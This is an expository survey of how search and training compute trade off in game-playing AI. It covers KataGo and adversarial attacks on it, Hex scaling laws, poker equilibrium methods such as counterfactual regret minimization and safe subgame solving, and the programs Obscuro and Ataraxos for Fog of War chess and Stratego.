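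In *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019), Lan, Li and colleagues take the 2,000-point gap as a hint that better training cannot easily replace search. DeepMind's *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) supports this view. It reports that longer searches made MuZero, a later program that also learns a model of the game, much stronger at Go throughout training. The gap understates search's contribution, because the network tested without search had learned from moves that search chose.

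Better methods also greatly reduced the computing power needed for training. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source program that overtook Facebook's ELF OpenGo after training for 19 days on about 27 graphics processors, or about 1.4 processor-years. ELF, which copied AlphaZero's method, had needed about 74 processor-years on the same type of chip. This is a compute-equivalent gain of about 50 in training, none of it from better hardware.

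Several changes contributed about equally. One is that KataGo searches thoroughly on a quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, so it finishes more games with the same compute. This helps because each game gives the network only one result from which to learn who wins. Another change trains the network to predict who will own each point on the board. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership of that corner shows where the mistake was, which the result alone can't.

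Some of the improvements would help in many games, but others rely on knowledge of Go. Wu found that adding a few Go-specific inputs still improved learning significantly. Human knowledge therefore still reduced the compute needed, even though the general methods Sutton favours had won. The KataGo project also used far more compute later, and by 2022 its training had taken over 15,000 days of processor time, about 30 times as much as the 2019 run.

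### Trading training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training and search can replace each other as sources of playing strength. He used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Hex boards can be any size, so he could vary the difficulty. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He stopped at 9×9 because it was the largest board on which an existing program could play perfectly and serve as a fixed standard.

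Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Results on small boards predicted results on larger ones well. Strength stopped rising at perfect play, the maximum the game allows.

To measure how training compute trades off against test-time compute, Jones took networks trained on the 9×9 board and varied the size of their searches from 1 to 512 positions. Ten times more training compute allowed about 15 times less test-time compute at the same strength. A network with 100 times the training compute could therefore look at one position, the smallest possible search, and match a less-trained network that searched about 225.

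A program needs compute for training only once, but for search on every move. At Jones's rate, training ten times longer reduces total compute only if the program would otherwise use almost ten times its original training compute on playing. The longer training therefore makes sense for a program with millions of users, but not for one that plays a single match.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, which are also small games. The exchange rate between training and search may not carry over to full-size Go. If it did, replacing the 1,600-position search that AlphaGo Zero used in self-play would take about 500 times more training, which would fit Lan and colleagues' view that search is hard to replace.

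### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

Elo ratings are based on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, A will probably beat C. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) report an exception. They trained an attacker that beats KataGo almost every time. KataGo beats the best professionals, but human amateurs beat the attacker.

The attacker learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it learned to exploit this one opponent rather than to play Go well. Training took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The resulting strategy gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

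One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but a retrained one succeeded again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defenses. The first alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

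The table shows how often attackers using these rings won. "Visits" are roughly the number of positions the defending program examines per move. Each defense faced an attacker trained against it.

| Defending program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| Same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
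| Same | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. Some of the other rates are based on few games, with 50 in the test at 10 million visits and 40 in the test at 100,000.

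More search helped but did not remove the weakness. KataGo is already stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, yet the undefended program still lost most of its games at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Search protected the defended networks better, probably because they judged the rings correctly more often when they looked further ahead.

The defenses also increased the compute needed for attacks. After the nine rounds, a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining convolution with a transformer significantly reduced the success of an attack that had worked 70% of the time. Tseng and colleagues describe such hybrids as more robust but still vulnerable. They also found a different weakness,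 in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and revives a dead enemy group. An attack using this weakness won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

### Does KataGo lack a concept?

A decent amateur can tell whether a ring of stones is in danger. KataGo's developer suggested that its network had learned a local rule for deciding whether a group will survive, and that this rule fails on large loops. A transformer network had the same weakness, which is evidence against blaming the convolutional design. The transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it.

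A contributor to the forum discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities. KataGo might have nearly the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training would fix, or it might have so many errors that a new attacker could always find another. The defense experiments give some support to the second, more worrying possibility. To people, the rings in the different attacks look much alike and are equally easy to handle, but training the networks against one kind did not protect them from the next. This suggests that the networks had not learned why a ring is vulnerable.

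But nobody trained the original KataGo to withstand such attacks. It learned by trying to beat copies of itself, and if those copies never set these traps, it gets no practice against them. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) similarly argues that AlphaZero's network only has to be good enough for the search to find strong moves in positions that come up, and may generalize poorly to unfamiliar ones. On this view, KataGo's record shows that training achieved what its designers intended, which was strong play on average.

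This explains the original weakness well, but not why the defenses failed. In the nine-round experiment, 18% of the defender's training games were against an attacker, so training did reward resistance to rings, though perhaps not enough. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them, which limited how many the defender faced. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of compute.

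Another option is to change the training method. In theory, idealized forms of self-play converge on an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's self-play training did not reach one. Both research teams suggest trying methods designed to approach an equilibrium, including some developed for poker.

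## Poker: why looking further ahead is not enough

Poker researchers turned to equilibrium methods because the search that works in chess and Go fails when players hold hidden cards. A chess position has the same value however the players reached it, so a program can search from there and ignore other parts of the game. In poker, the value of a bet depends on what the opponent believes about the bettor's cards. That belief depends on how often the bettor would make the same bet with other cards.

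Most of the research concerns heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages. In four rounds of betting, a player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. If nobody folds, the better hand wins. Limit hold'em fixes the size of each bet, while no-limit hold'em allows any bet up to all of a player's chips.

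### A bluffing game worked in full

Suppose the pot holds 1 unit. Player A is equally likely to have a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose, and only A knows which. A can bet 1 unit or check. If A checks, both players show their hands immediately. If A bets, player B can fold, which gives A the pot, or call by putting in 1 unit.

With a winning hand, A gets 1 by checking. If A bets instead, A gets 1 if B folds and 2 if B calls. Betting is never worse, so A always bets. With a losing hand, A gets nothing by checking. Betting a losing hand is a bluff, which gains 1 if B folds and loses 1 if B calls. The remaining unknowns are b, the share of losing hands that A bluffs, and c, the share of A's bets that B calls.

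If A never bluffs, B can safely fold to every bet, and A wins the pot half the time, for an average of 0.5. If A always bluffs, B should call every bet. A is then equally likely to gain 2 or lose 1, which again averages 0.5.

A does better by making B indifferent between calling and folding. For every winning hand that A bets, A also bets b losing hands. Calling earns B 2 against a bluff (the pot plus A's bet) and costs 1 against a winning hand, while folding earns 0. B is indifferent when

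2b − 1 = 0, so b = 1/2.

B can make A indifferent in the same way. A bluff gains 1 when B folds and loses 1 when B calls, and giving up earns 0, so

(1 − c) − c = 0, so c = 1/2.

At these frequencies, A earns an average of 1.5 with winning hands and 0 with losing hands, or 0.75 overall. The table shows why A cannot do better against a good opponent.

| Share of losing hands A bluffs | A's average if B always folds | A's average if B always calls | Worse of the two |
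|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| A quarter | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Three quarters | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| All | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two frequencies form an equilibrium. Both players use mixed strategies, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. The bluffs earn nothing themselves, but they get B to call half the time when A has a winning hand.

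The value of a bluff in this game depends on how often the player bluffs. Against good replies, a bluff gains 1 for a player who almost never bluffs, breaks even for one who bluffs at the equilibrium rate and loses 1 for one who always bluffs. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, their paper on the program Libratus, Brown and Sandholm make the general point that an action's value depends on the probability of playing it.

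An equilibrium strategy does not win as much as possible from weak players. If B folded every time, A could earn 1 by always bluffing, but B could then punish A by starting to call. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), an interview with one of Libratus's two creators, Brown said that people are good at finding such weaknesses. His team therefore aimed for a strategy that opponents could not beat even if they knew it.

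### Why correct scores are not enough

In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), Brown, Sandholm and Amos use a version of rock-paper-scissors to show how ordinary search fails. In their version, any win involving scissors counts double. At equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Each choice then has an average value of zero.

A program that looks one move ahead, with exactly correct scores, finds that rock, paper and scissors all score zero. Those scores don't favor 40-40-20 over any other mix. If the program plays rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each, an opponent who always plays paper beats it by 0.6 points per game on average. In chess, by contrast, a program with perfect scores could play perfectly by looking one move ahead.

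Searching to the end of the game does not solve the problem if the search starts in the middle. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a coin game to explain why. Player A sees how a coin landed and can either sell the coin or play. Selling heads earns A $0.50, and selling tails costs A $0.50. If A plays, player B guesses how the coin landed. A correct guess costs A $1, and a wrong one earns A $1.

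Let h be the probability that B guesses heads. When the coin is heads, playing earns A (1 − h) − h = 1 − 2h on average. B wants playing to be no better for A than selling, so 1 − 2h = 0.5 and h = 0.25. With tails, playing then earns A −$0.50, the same as selling. If the two sale prices are swapped, the same reasoning gives h = 0.75. B's best guessing strategy therefore depends on the value of an option that A has already turned down, even though the guessing part of the game is unchanged.

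### Counterfactual regret minimization

One solution is to work out a strategy for the entire game in advance. The earliest method listed every complete plan a player could follow, which was impractical even for very small games. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that a poker game with six cards and 288 decision points has more than 10^86 such plans. A decision point is everything a player can see when choosing, so situations that differ only in the opponent's cards count as one. In the 1990s researchers found a method that didn't require listing every plan, but the memory it needed still grew with the square of the number of decision points.

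Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), published in 2007, needs memory only in proportion to that number. It takes the rules of a game and returns an approximate equilibrium. For every action at every decision point, the program stores a running total called regret, which measures how much better that action would have done than the program's own mix of actions. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose each action a with a probability proportional to its regret R(a), treating negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, choose all actions equally often.
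2. Calculate v(a), the average result of each action if both players use their current strategies afterward, and the average over the current mix, V = Σ p(a) × v(a).
3. Update every regret: new R(a) = old R(a) + w × (v(a) − V).
4. Add the current strategy to a running average, which is the final answer.

The weight w is the probability that chance and the opponent's choices would lead to this decision point. It leaves out the player's own choices, as if the player had tried to reach it, which is why the method is called counterfactual. If the weight included those choices, the program would stop learning about situations it currently avoids.

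In the bluffing game, suppose B calls 20% of bets and A bluffs with half the losing hands. With a losing hand, bluffing earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, giving up earns 0, and A's current mix of the two earns 0.3. A gets a losing hand half the time, so w is 1/2. A's regret for bluffing rises by 1/2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15, and the regret for giving up falls by the same amount. If both regrets were zero before, A now bluffs with every losing hand. Calling then becomes profitable for B, who gradually calls more. Once B calls more than half the time, bluffing loses money and A's regret for bluffing falls. A's bluffing frequency and B's calling frequency keep swinging, but their averages approach one half.

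In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, CFR's average strategies provably approach an equilibrium. The upper bound on their error after T rounds is proportional to 1/√T, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. CFR therefore needs a lot of computation, although in practice the error often falls faster than the bound.

Better versions of the algorithm have reduced the computation needed. Brown's *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* gives an extreme example with three actions that pay 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The algorithm tries all three equally in the first round, and the average payoff is so low that the actions paying 0 and 1 both look very good by comparison. A 2014 version called CFR+, which resets negative regrets to zero, needs 471,407 rounds to settle on the best action. Giving later rounds more weight reduces this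 to 970.

### Solving limit hold'em

In 2015 Bowling and his co-authors announced that they had used CFR+ to essentially solve heads-up limit hold'em. The game has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, or 1.38 × 10^13 after merging equivalent ones. Computing the solution, called Cepheus, took 1,579 rounds on 4,800 processor cores over 68.5 days. That is 900 core-years, or about 7.9 million core-hours (one core running for one hour).

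Researchers measure such a strategy by its exploitability, which is how much more it loses to the opponent best able to beat it than an equilibrium strategy would. They express this in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The big blind is a forced bet at the start of a hand. Professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb from weaker players, and in no-limit hold'em a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb. Cepheus's exploitability is 0.986 mbb. Even someone who played its perfect counterstrategy 12 hours a day for 70 years could not reliably show that it was beatable.

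The full game was about 360 times larger than the largest simplified version anyone had solved by 2012, which had 3.8 × 10^10 decision points. The team needed the cluster, the faster method and a compression scheme that fit 262 terabytes of data into less than 11 terabytes. More computation kept reducing exploitability because CFR+ was already approaching the right answer.

### Shrinking a game that is too large

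No-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points. It is so many times larger than limit hold'em that computing power would take nearly 500 years to grow by the same factor, even if it doubled every year.

Researchers therefore solve an abstraction, a smaller game that resembles the real one. They allow only certain bet sizes, since a bet of $101 is much like a bet of $100, and they treat similar hands as identical. Libratus's abstraction sorted 2.4 billion card combinations in the last betting round into 1.25 million groups. The solution to the small game is called a blueprint. When an opponent makes a bet that isn't in the abstraction, the program rounds it to a nearby size.

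Beginning in 2006, research groups entered such programs in an annual competition. *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), a set of lecture slides, describes it as a competition of scaling models. But programs with larger abstractions did not beat the best human players. In 2015, Carnegie Mellon's Claudico lost to four professionals by 91 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand over 80,000 hands.

The programs also had weaknesses that matches against each other did not reveal. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports a test that uses full knowledge of a program's strategy to search for its mistakes. In this test, four leading programs each lost more than 3,000 mbb per hand, over four times what they would have lost by always folding.

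Rounding bets was a large part of the problem. The supplement to *DeepStack* describes a strategy that took about 14 processor-years to compute. The extra computation went into distinguishing every hand, and the strategy still lost 2,403 mbb per hand when the opponent used bet sizes that it had to round.

A program can also improve in matches while becoming easier to exploit. Hyperborean 2009, a limit hold'em program, used a more detailed abstraction than earlier versions but solved it in separate pieces that were not guaranteed to fit together. It lost less to Cepheus than its 2008 predecessor did (19 mbb instead of 23), but its exploitability rose from 267 to 441.

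### Solving part of the game safely

As a hand progresses, the rest of the game, called a subgame, becomes small enough to solve in more detail. The obvious method assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, estimates their likely cards on that basis and finds the best strategy. Researchers call this unsafe subgame solving because the opponent can play differently.

Suppose that in the coin game's blueprint, A plays with three quarters of heads and half of tails. When A plays, the coin is then heads 60% of the time, so B's best reply is to guess heads every time. But A can respond by selling every heads and playing only with tails, which earns $0.75 on average, while B's optimal guessing strategy would hold A to zero. A computer a million times faster would only reach "always guess heads" sooner, because the calculation was already exact. The mistake is in assuming that A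 will keep following the blueprint after B changes strategy.

Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, found the first way to solve subgames separately while keeping a guarantee for the full game. The condition, for every hand x that the opponent might hold, is

V_new(x) ≤ V_blueprint(x),

where V is the most that the opponent could earn with that hand from this point on. If no hand gains from the new strategy, the opponent has no new reason to steer toward the subgame. "Always guess heads" breaks this rule, because it raises A's value for playing with tails from $0.50 to $1.

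The program enforces the condition by adding an imaginary choice at the start of the subgame. With each hand, the opponent can accept V_blueprint(x) and leave, or play on. The program then solves this enlarged subgame with CFR. The blueprint already satisfies the condition, so the solution cannot be worse, and the finer detail often makes it better.

For three years hardly anyone used safe methods in competition because they were too cautious and lost to unsafe ones. Brown and Sandholm made two main changes. First, they replaced the worst-case limits on the opponent's earnings with realistic estimates. If these are off by at most Δ, the resulting strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest that solving the subgames could achieve. Second, they defended less against hands that an opponent would hold only after an earlier mistake. For example, a good player folds a two and a seven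 of different suits immediately, so the strategy for later rounds can do slightly worse against that hand.

The table shows exploitability, in mbb per hand, in a shortened form of no-limit hold'em that Brown and Sandholm used for testing.

| Card groups in the blueprint | Blueprint alone | With unsafe solving | With improved safe solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 284 | 66 | 49 |
| 2,000 | 165 | 38 | 39 |
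| 30,000 | 41 | 397 | 10 |

Adding unsafe solving to the most detailed blueprint made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable. But unsafe solving often works well. In a smaller version of the game, it beat the safe method for two of the three blueprints. Libratus used it once in each hand, when it first reached the third betting round, and used safe solving after that. Still, unsafe solving is unreliable, and more computation does not make it more reliable.

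### Five programs and the computing they used

DeepStack, from a team led by the University of Alberta, solves a new subgame each time it acts. It uses a neural network to estimate values a few actions ahead instead of calculating to the end of the hand. A chess network can score a single position, but DeepStack's network needs the probability of every hand that each player might hold. Together, these probabilities have a definite value. In the rock-paper-scissors game, "A has chosen rock" has no fixed value, but "A chose rock with 80% probability and the others with 10% each" is worth −0.6 to A.

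Moravčík and colleagues proved that, if DeepStack considered every possible bet, its exploitability would be less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where ε is the network's largest error, T is the number of CFR rounds per decision, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Thinking longer reduces the second term but leaves the first, so a guarantee of near-perfect play also needs a more accurate network. (The real program considers only a few bet sizes, so the proof does not strictly cover it.)

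The team trained the main networks on 11 million random poker situations that they had solved in advance. This took over 175 core-years and half a year of graphics-processor time. In late 2016 DeepStack beat 33 professionals by an average of 492 mbb per hand over 44,852 hands. The test that had found such large weaknesses in earlier programs found none in DeepStack. But its opponents were not specialists in the two-player game, and Brown, Sandholm and Amos point out that it was never shown to beat the best earlier programs.

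In January 2017, Libratus beat four specialists by 147 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand over 120,000 hands. It followed a detailed blueprint in the first two betting rounds and solved subgames in the later rounds. When an opponent made an unexpected bet in those later rounds, Libratus solved a new subgame that included it. In a small test game, solving these new subgames reduced exploitability from 1,465 to 119 mbb. Each night, the program computed responses to the bet sizes that had done the most to expose gaps in its blueprint that day.

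Sources differ on how much computing power Libratus used. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) gives figures of around 15 million core-hours for developing Libratus's strategies and 1,400 cores during play. Brown's slides give 3 million core-hours for training, at a cost of about $100,000, and 1,200 cores during play. The larger core-hour figure may include work beyond the final training run, but neither source explains the difference.

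In 2018 Brown, Sandholm and Amos built Modicum, which needed only 700 core-hours of preparation and ran on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. In the first two rounds, Modicum looks ahead only to the end of the current round. At that point, it lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand, such as folding more often or raising more often. The opponent must make the same choice in all situations they can't tell apart. Modicum therefore has to find a strategy that holds up against each of these strategies. In the rock-paper-scissors game, letting the opponent choose in this way is enough to recover the 40-40-20 mix.

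The researchers tested Modicum against Baby Tartanian8, which won the annual competition in 2016, and Slumbot, which won it in 2018. Both opponents looked up their moves in precomputed tables.

| Version of Modicum | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb per hand) | Result against Slumbot (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 | −11 |
| Ordinary search, one value per position | −10 | −1 |
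| Search with several opponent strategies | +6 | +11 |

Ordinary search recovered most of the deficit against Baby Tartanian8, so an unsound search can still be useful. But in a separate test of responses to an unexpected bet, search with a single value was more exploitable than rounding the bet. Search with 16 values did almost as well as if the blueprint had included the bet.

Pluribus, from 2019, used a similar method in six-player no-limit hold'em. It computed its blueprint in eight days with 12,400 core-hours, for less than $150, and ran on 28 cores. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy can lose, and CFR isn't guaranteed to find one. The researchers went ahead without these guarantees, and Pluribus beat groups of five professionals over 10,000 hands.

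| Program | Game | Computation before play | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus, 2015 | Two-player limit | 7.9 million core-hours | Looks up a stored strategy |
| DeepStack, 2017 | Two-player no-limit | 1.5 million core-hours, plus half a graphics-processor year | 1 graphics processor |
| Libratus, 2017 | Two-player no-limit | 3 or 15 million core-hours | 1,200 or 1,400 cores |
| Modicum, 2018 | Two-player no-limit | 700 core-hours | 4 cores |
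| Pluribus, 2019 | Six-player no-limit | 12,400 core-hours | 28 cores |

Pluribus used between 240 and 1,200 times less computation before play than Libratus, depending on which Libratus figure is right. Because the two programs played different games, this ratio is not an exact compute-equivalent gain. But computers did not become hundreds of times cheaper in two years, so most of the reduction must have come from better methods.

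### How much training did search replace?

In his TED talk *AI won't plateau — if we give it time to think*, Brown (2025) said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. In his 2026 slides, he traces the comparison between search and scale to the 2017 paper on safe subgame solving. The paper does not include the 100,000 figure, but its data allow a rough check if we measure the program's size by the number of card groups in its blueprint.

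In the paper's two flop games, which end after the second betting round, a blueprint with 200 groups plus search did about as well as a blueprint alone with 20,000 to 25,000 groups. Adding search therefore helped about as much as using a little over 100 times as many groups, and the experiments covered this range of group counts directly.

The larger figure seems to come from a game with a third betting round, in which blueprints with 200, 2,000 and 20,000 groups had exploitabilities of 685, 465 and 346 mbb. Adding search to the largest blueprint reduced its exploitability to 73 mbb. If each tenfold increase in size kept cutting exploitability by about 29%, the average in these data, the largest blueprint would have to be roughly 40,000 times larger to do as well without search. The same calculation gives about 90,000 times for the middle blueprint and 150,000 times for the smallest.

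100,000 is a reasonable extrapolation of the trend, but nobody built a program of that size. The trend also cannot continue that far for the largest blueprint, because the third round has only about 55 million distinct card situations, or 2,800 times 20,000. A blueprint with that many groups would treat every situation separately, and its exploitability should fall almost to zero if it were fully solved.

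Modicum narrowly beat Baby Tartanian8, which had taken about 2 million core-hours to prepare, nearly 2,900 times as many as Modicum. Modicum also computes during play, using four cores for an average of 20 seconds per hand. At that rate, it would have to play about 90 million hands before its total computation equaled Baby Tartanian8's.

These savings depend on search methods designed for hidden information. Brown said in the Imbue interview that the ways of using extra computation in poker and Go had been relatively specific to each game. *Student of Games* (2021) combined safe re-solving with learned values in one system for games with and without hidden information. Hold'em is also convenient because a player can hold only 1,326 different two-card hands, few enough for a program to keep a probability for each. In Stratego, each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, which leaves too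 many possibilities for any program to list.

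## Stratego, Fog of War chess and Diplomacy: large secrets and other people

Two-player hold'em has about 1.6 million possible combinations of hands, few enough for a program to keep them all in memory and solve for them together. In Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, the number of possibilities can reach 10^18. Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements of pieces.

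Programs beat the strongest human players of Stratego and Fog of War chess in 2024 and 2025. Neither program needed a supercomputer, because researchers had found ways to avoid tracking every possibility. Diplomacy is hard because players need allies to win, and a program that has only practiced against itself may not know what human allies expect.

### What each player thinks the other knows

A poker program has to plan for hands it does not hold, because the opponent cannot rule them out. Its plan must cover every situation the opponent might consider possible, every situation the program could not rule out if one of those were real, and so on. Researchers call the full collection the common-knowledge set.

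This set can be huge even when both players know a lot. Suppose a dealer picks a number from 1 to 1,000. Player A learns which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on contains it, and player B learns which of the pairs 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and so on contains it. If the number is 4, A knows that it is 3 or 4. But if it were 3, B would think it might be 2, and if it were 2, A would think it might be 1. The same chain runs upward through 5, 6 and 7 to 1,000, so the common-knowledge set contains all 1,000 numbers even though each player has narrowed the possibilities to two.

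A Fog of War chess player often faces about a million possible positions, and sometimes a billion. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) gives an example of two positions, each two moves into the game, that look unrelated. Nine steps of "I think that you think" connect them, so a program using the poker methods would have to consider both. Just listing 10^18 positions at a billion per second would take about 32 years.

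### Obscuro: ignoring remote possibilities

Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, follows only the first few steps of the chain. It drops a position if it knows that the opponent knows that it knows the position is not the real one. In the number game, A would keep the numbers 1 to 6 and ignore the other 994. This is unsafe in theory, because the dropped cases can affect the best move, but it usually works in practice.

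Obscuro keeps a list of all positions consistent with what it has seen, usually no more than a million. Before each move, it adds a few hundred of them, chosen at random, to what it saved from its previous calculation. It then repeatedly approximates an equilibrium, using a version of counterfactual regret minimization, and extends the lines of play that matter most to that equilibrium. Stockfish 14 scores the new positions as if both players could see the whole board. When time runs out, Obscuro chooses at random among at most three moves.

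In 2024 Obscuro, running on consumer hardware, beat the top-ranked player on Chess.com by 16 games to 4. Each player had three minutes plus two seconds per move. Such fast games may favor a program, but people rarely play Fog of War chess at slower speeds. Obscuro also won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength.

Zhang and Sandholm tested which parts of the program mattered by changing one part at a time and playing the full version against each altered version at five seconds per move. The Elo figures here are converted from the match scores.

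| Change | Full version's score | Elo points lost by the change |
|---|---|---|
| Simple handwritten scoring replaces Stockfish's | 81.9% | 262 |
| Random choice among more moves | 70.2% | 149 |
| Part of the previous strategy stays fixed | 58.0% | 56 |
| Both players explore while the search tree grows | 53.3% | 23 |
| All starting positions get equal weight | 53.3% | 23 |

Limiting randomness helped a great deal, even though players must be unpredictable in this game. The computed strategy is only approximate, and some of the moves it occasionally selects are mistakes.

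Zhang and Sandholm also tested how much extra thinking time helps. They ran matches of 10,000 games in which one version had twice as long per move as the other. The table shows the scores of the version with more time.

| Seconds per move | Longer-thinking version's score | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 against 1/16 | 56.4% | 45 |
| 1/4 against 1/8 | 56.5% | 45 |
| 1/2 against 1/4 | 56.7% | 47 |
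| 1 against 1/2 | 54.0% | 28 |
| 2 against 1 | 53.7% | 26 |
| 4 against 2 | 52.3% | 16 |
| 8 against 4 | 52.4% | 17 |
| 16 against 8 | 52.3% | 16 |

The gain per doubling fell by about two-thirds and then seemed to level off, although the margin of error is around six points. In total, 256 times as much thinking added about 240 points, slightly less than Stockfish's scoring function did. That function uses a neural network trained elsewhere, so Obscuro's consumer hardware does not account for all the computing behind its play.

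When thinking time rose from one second to sixteen, Obscuro gained about 75 Elo points, while the ordinary chess program Komodo Dragon gained 180 over the same four doublings. This does not necessarily mean that search is less useful when information is hidden, because a given improvement in play produces a smaller rating gain in a game with more luck. If a coin toss decided a fifth of all games, even a player who won all the others would score only 90%, a lead of about 380 Elo points.

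### Stratego: two programs with very different budgets

Obscuro's method requires holding every possible position in memory, which is infeasible in Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board. Players take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both pieces, and the lower-ranked one usually leaves the board. Capturing the enemy flag wins the game.

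DeepMind's program DeepNash, published in 2022, learned Stratego through self-play and did not search during games. It won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon, but most strong players had left the site by then, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

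Sokota and his co-authors built a rival program, Ataraxos. In 2025 it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an archive of the games, notes that Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt, so he could look for weaknesses from one game to the next. The researchers spread the match over three weeks and paid him a bonus for every win or draw.

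This is the closest to a controlled comparison among the games with hidden information. Both programs learned the same game from self-play, and the one with the much smaller budget played better.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | 1,024 Google AI chip nodes for two to three months | 16 Nvidia H100 processors for a week, plus 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
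| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 160 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | About 50 billion |
| World championship demonstration | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

Sokota and colleagues put the cost of Ataraxos's main training run at about 1/500 of DeepNash's. That overstates the algorithmic progress somewhat, because newer chips do more operations per dollar. Ataraxos needed about 1/30 as many games, a figure that doesn't depend on chip prices. The remaining factor of roughly 15 is the lower cost per game, which came from some mix of newer chips, a faster simulator and different network designs. The comparison is also limited because DeepNash's training time comes from one developer's memory and the two programs never played each other. DeepMind told the researchers that DeepNash's code no longer works.

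### How Ataraxos learned and searched

Self-play often goes in circles when players have secrets, as the bluffing and calling frequencies did in the poker example. Poker programs average out these swings, but Ataraxos damps them as it learns. In simplified form, each update looks for a new strategy p that makes this quantity as large as possible:

Σ p(a) × q(a) − α × D(p, random) − β × D(p, old)

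Here q(a) is the estimated value of move a, and D(p, r) = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a)/r(a)) measures how far strategy p is from strategy r. The α term pulls the strategy toward random play, and the β term keeps it close to the previous strategy.

Early in training, Ataraxos makes large updates with a strong pull toward randomness, and both shrink over time. The program stays weak if the pull fades too slowly. If it fades too quickly, the program improves rapidly at first but becomes predictable, so it is easy to exploit and can't learn much more.

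The researchers also trained Ataraxos only on moves that turned out much better or worse than expected. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster, and the program learned more from each game. In tests, playing strength changed substantially when they removed this filter, the fading pull toward randomness, or the gradual reduction in update size.

A separate belief network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces by training on self-play games, where the pieces' identities are known. It predicts them one at a time, so it can produce likely arrangements without listing every possible one.

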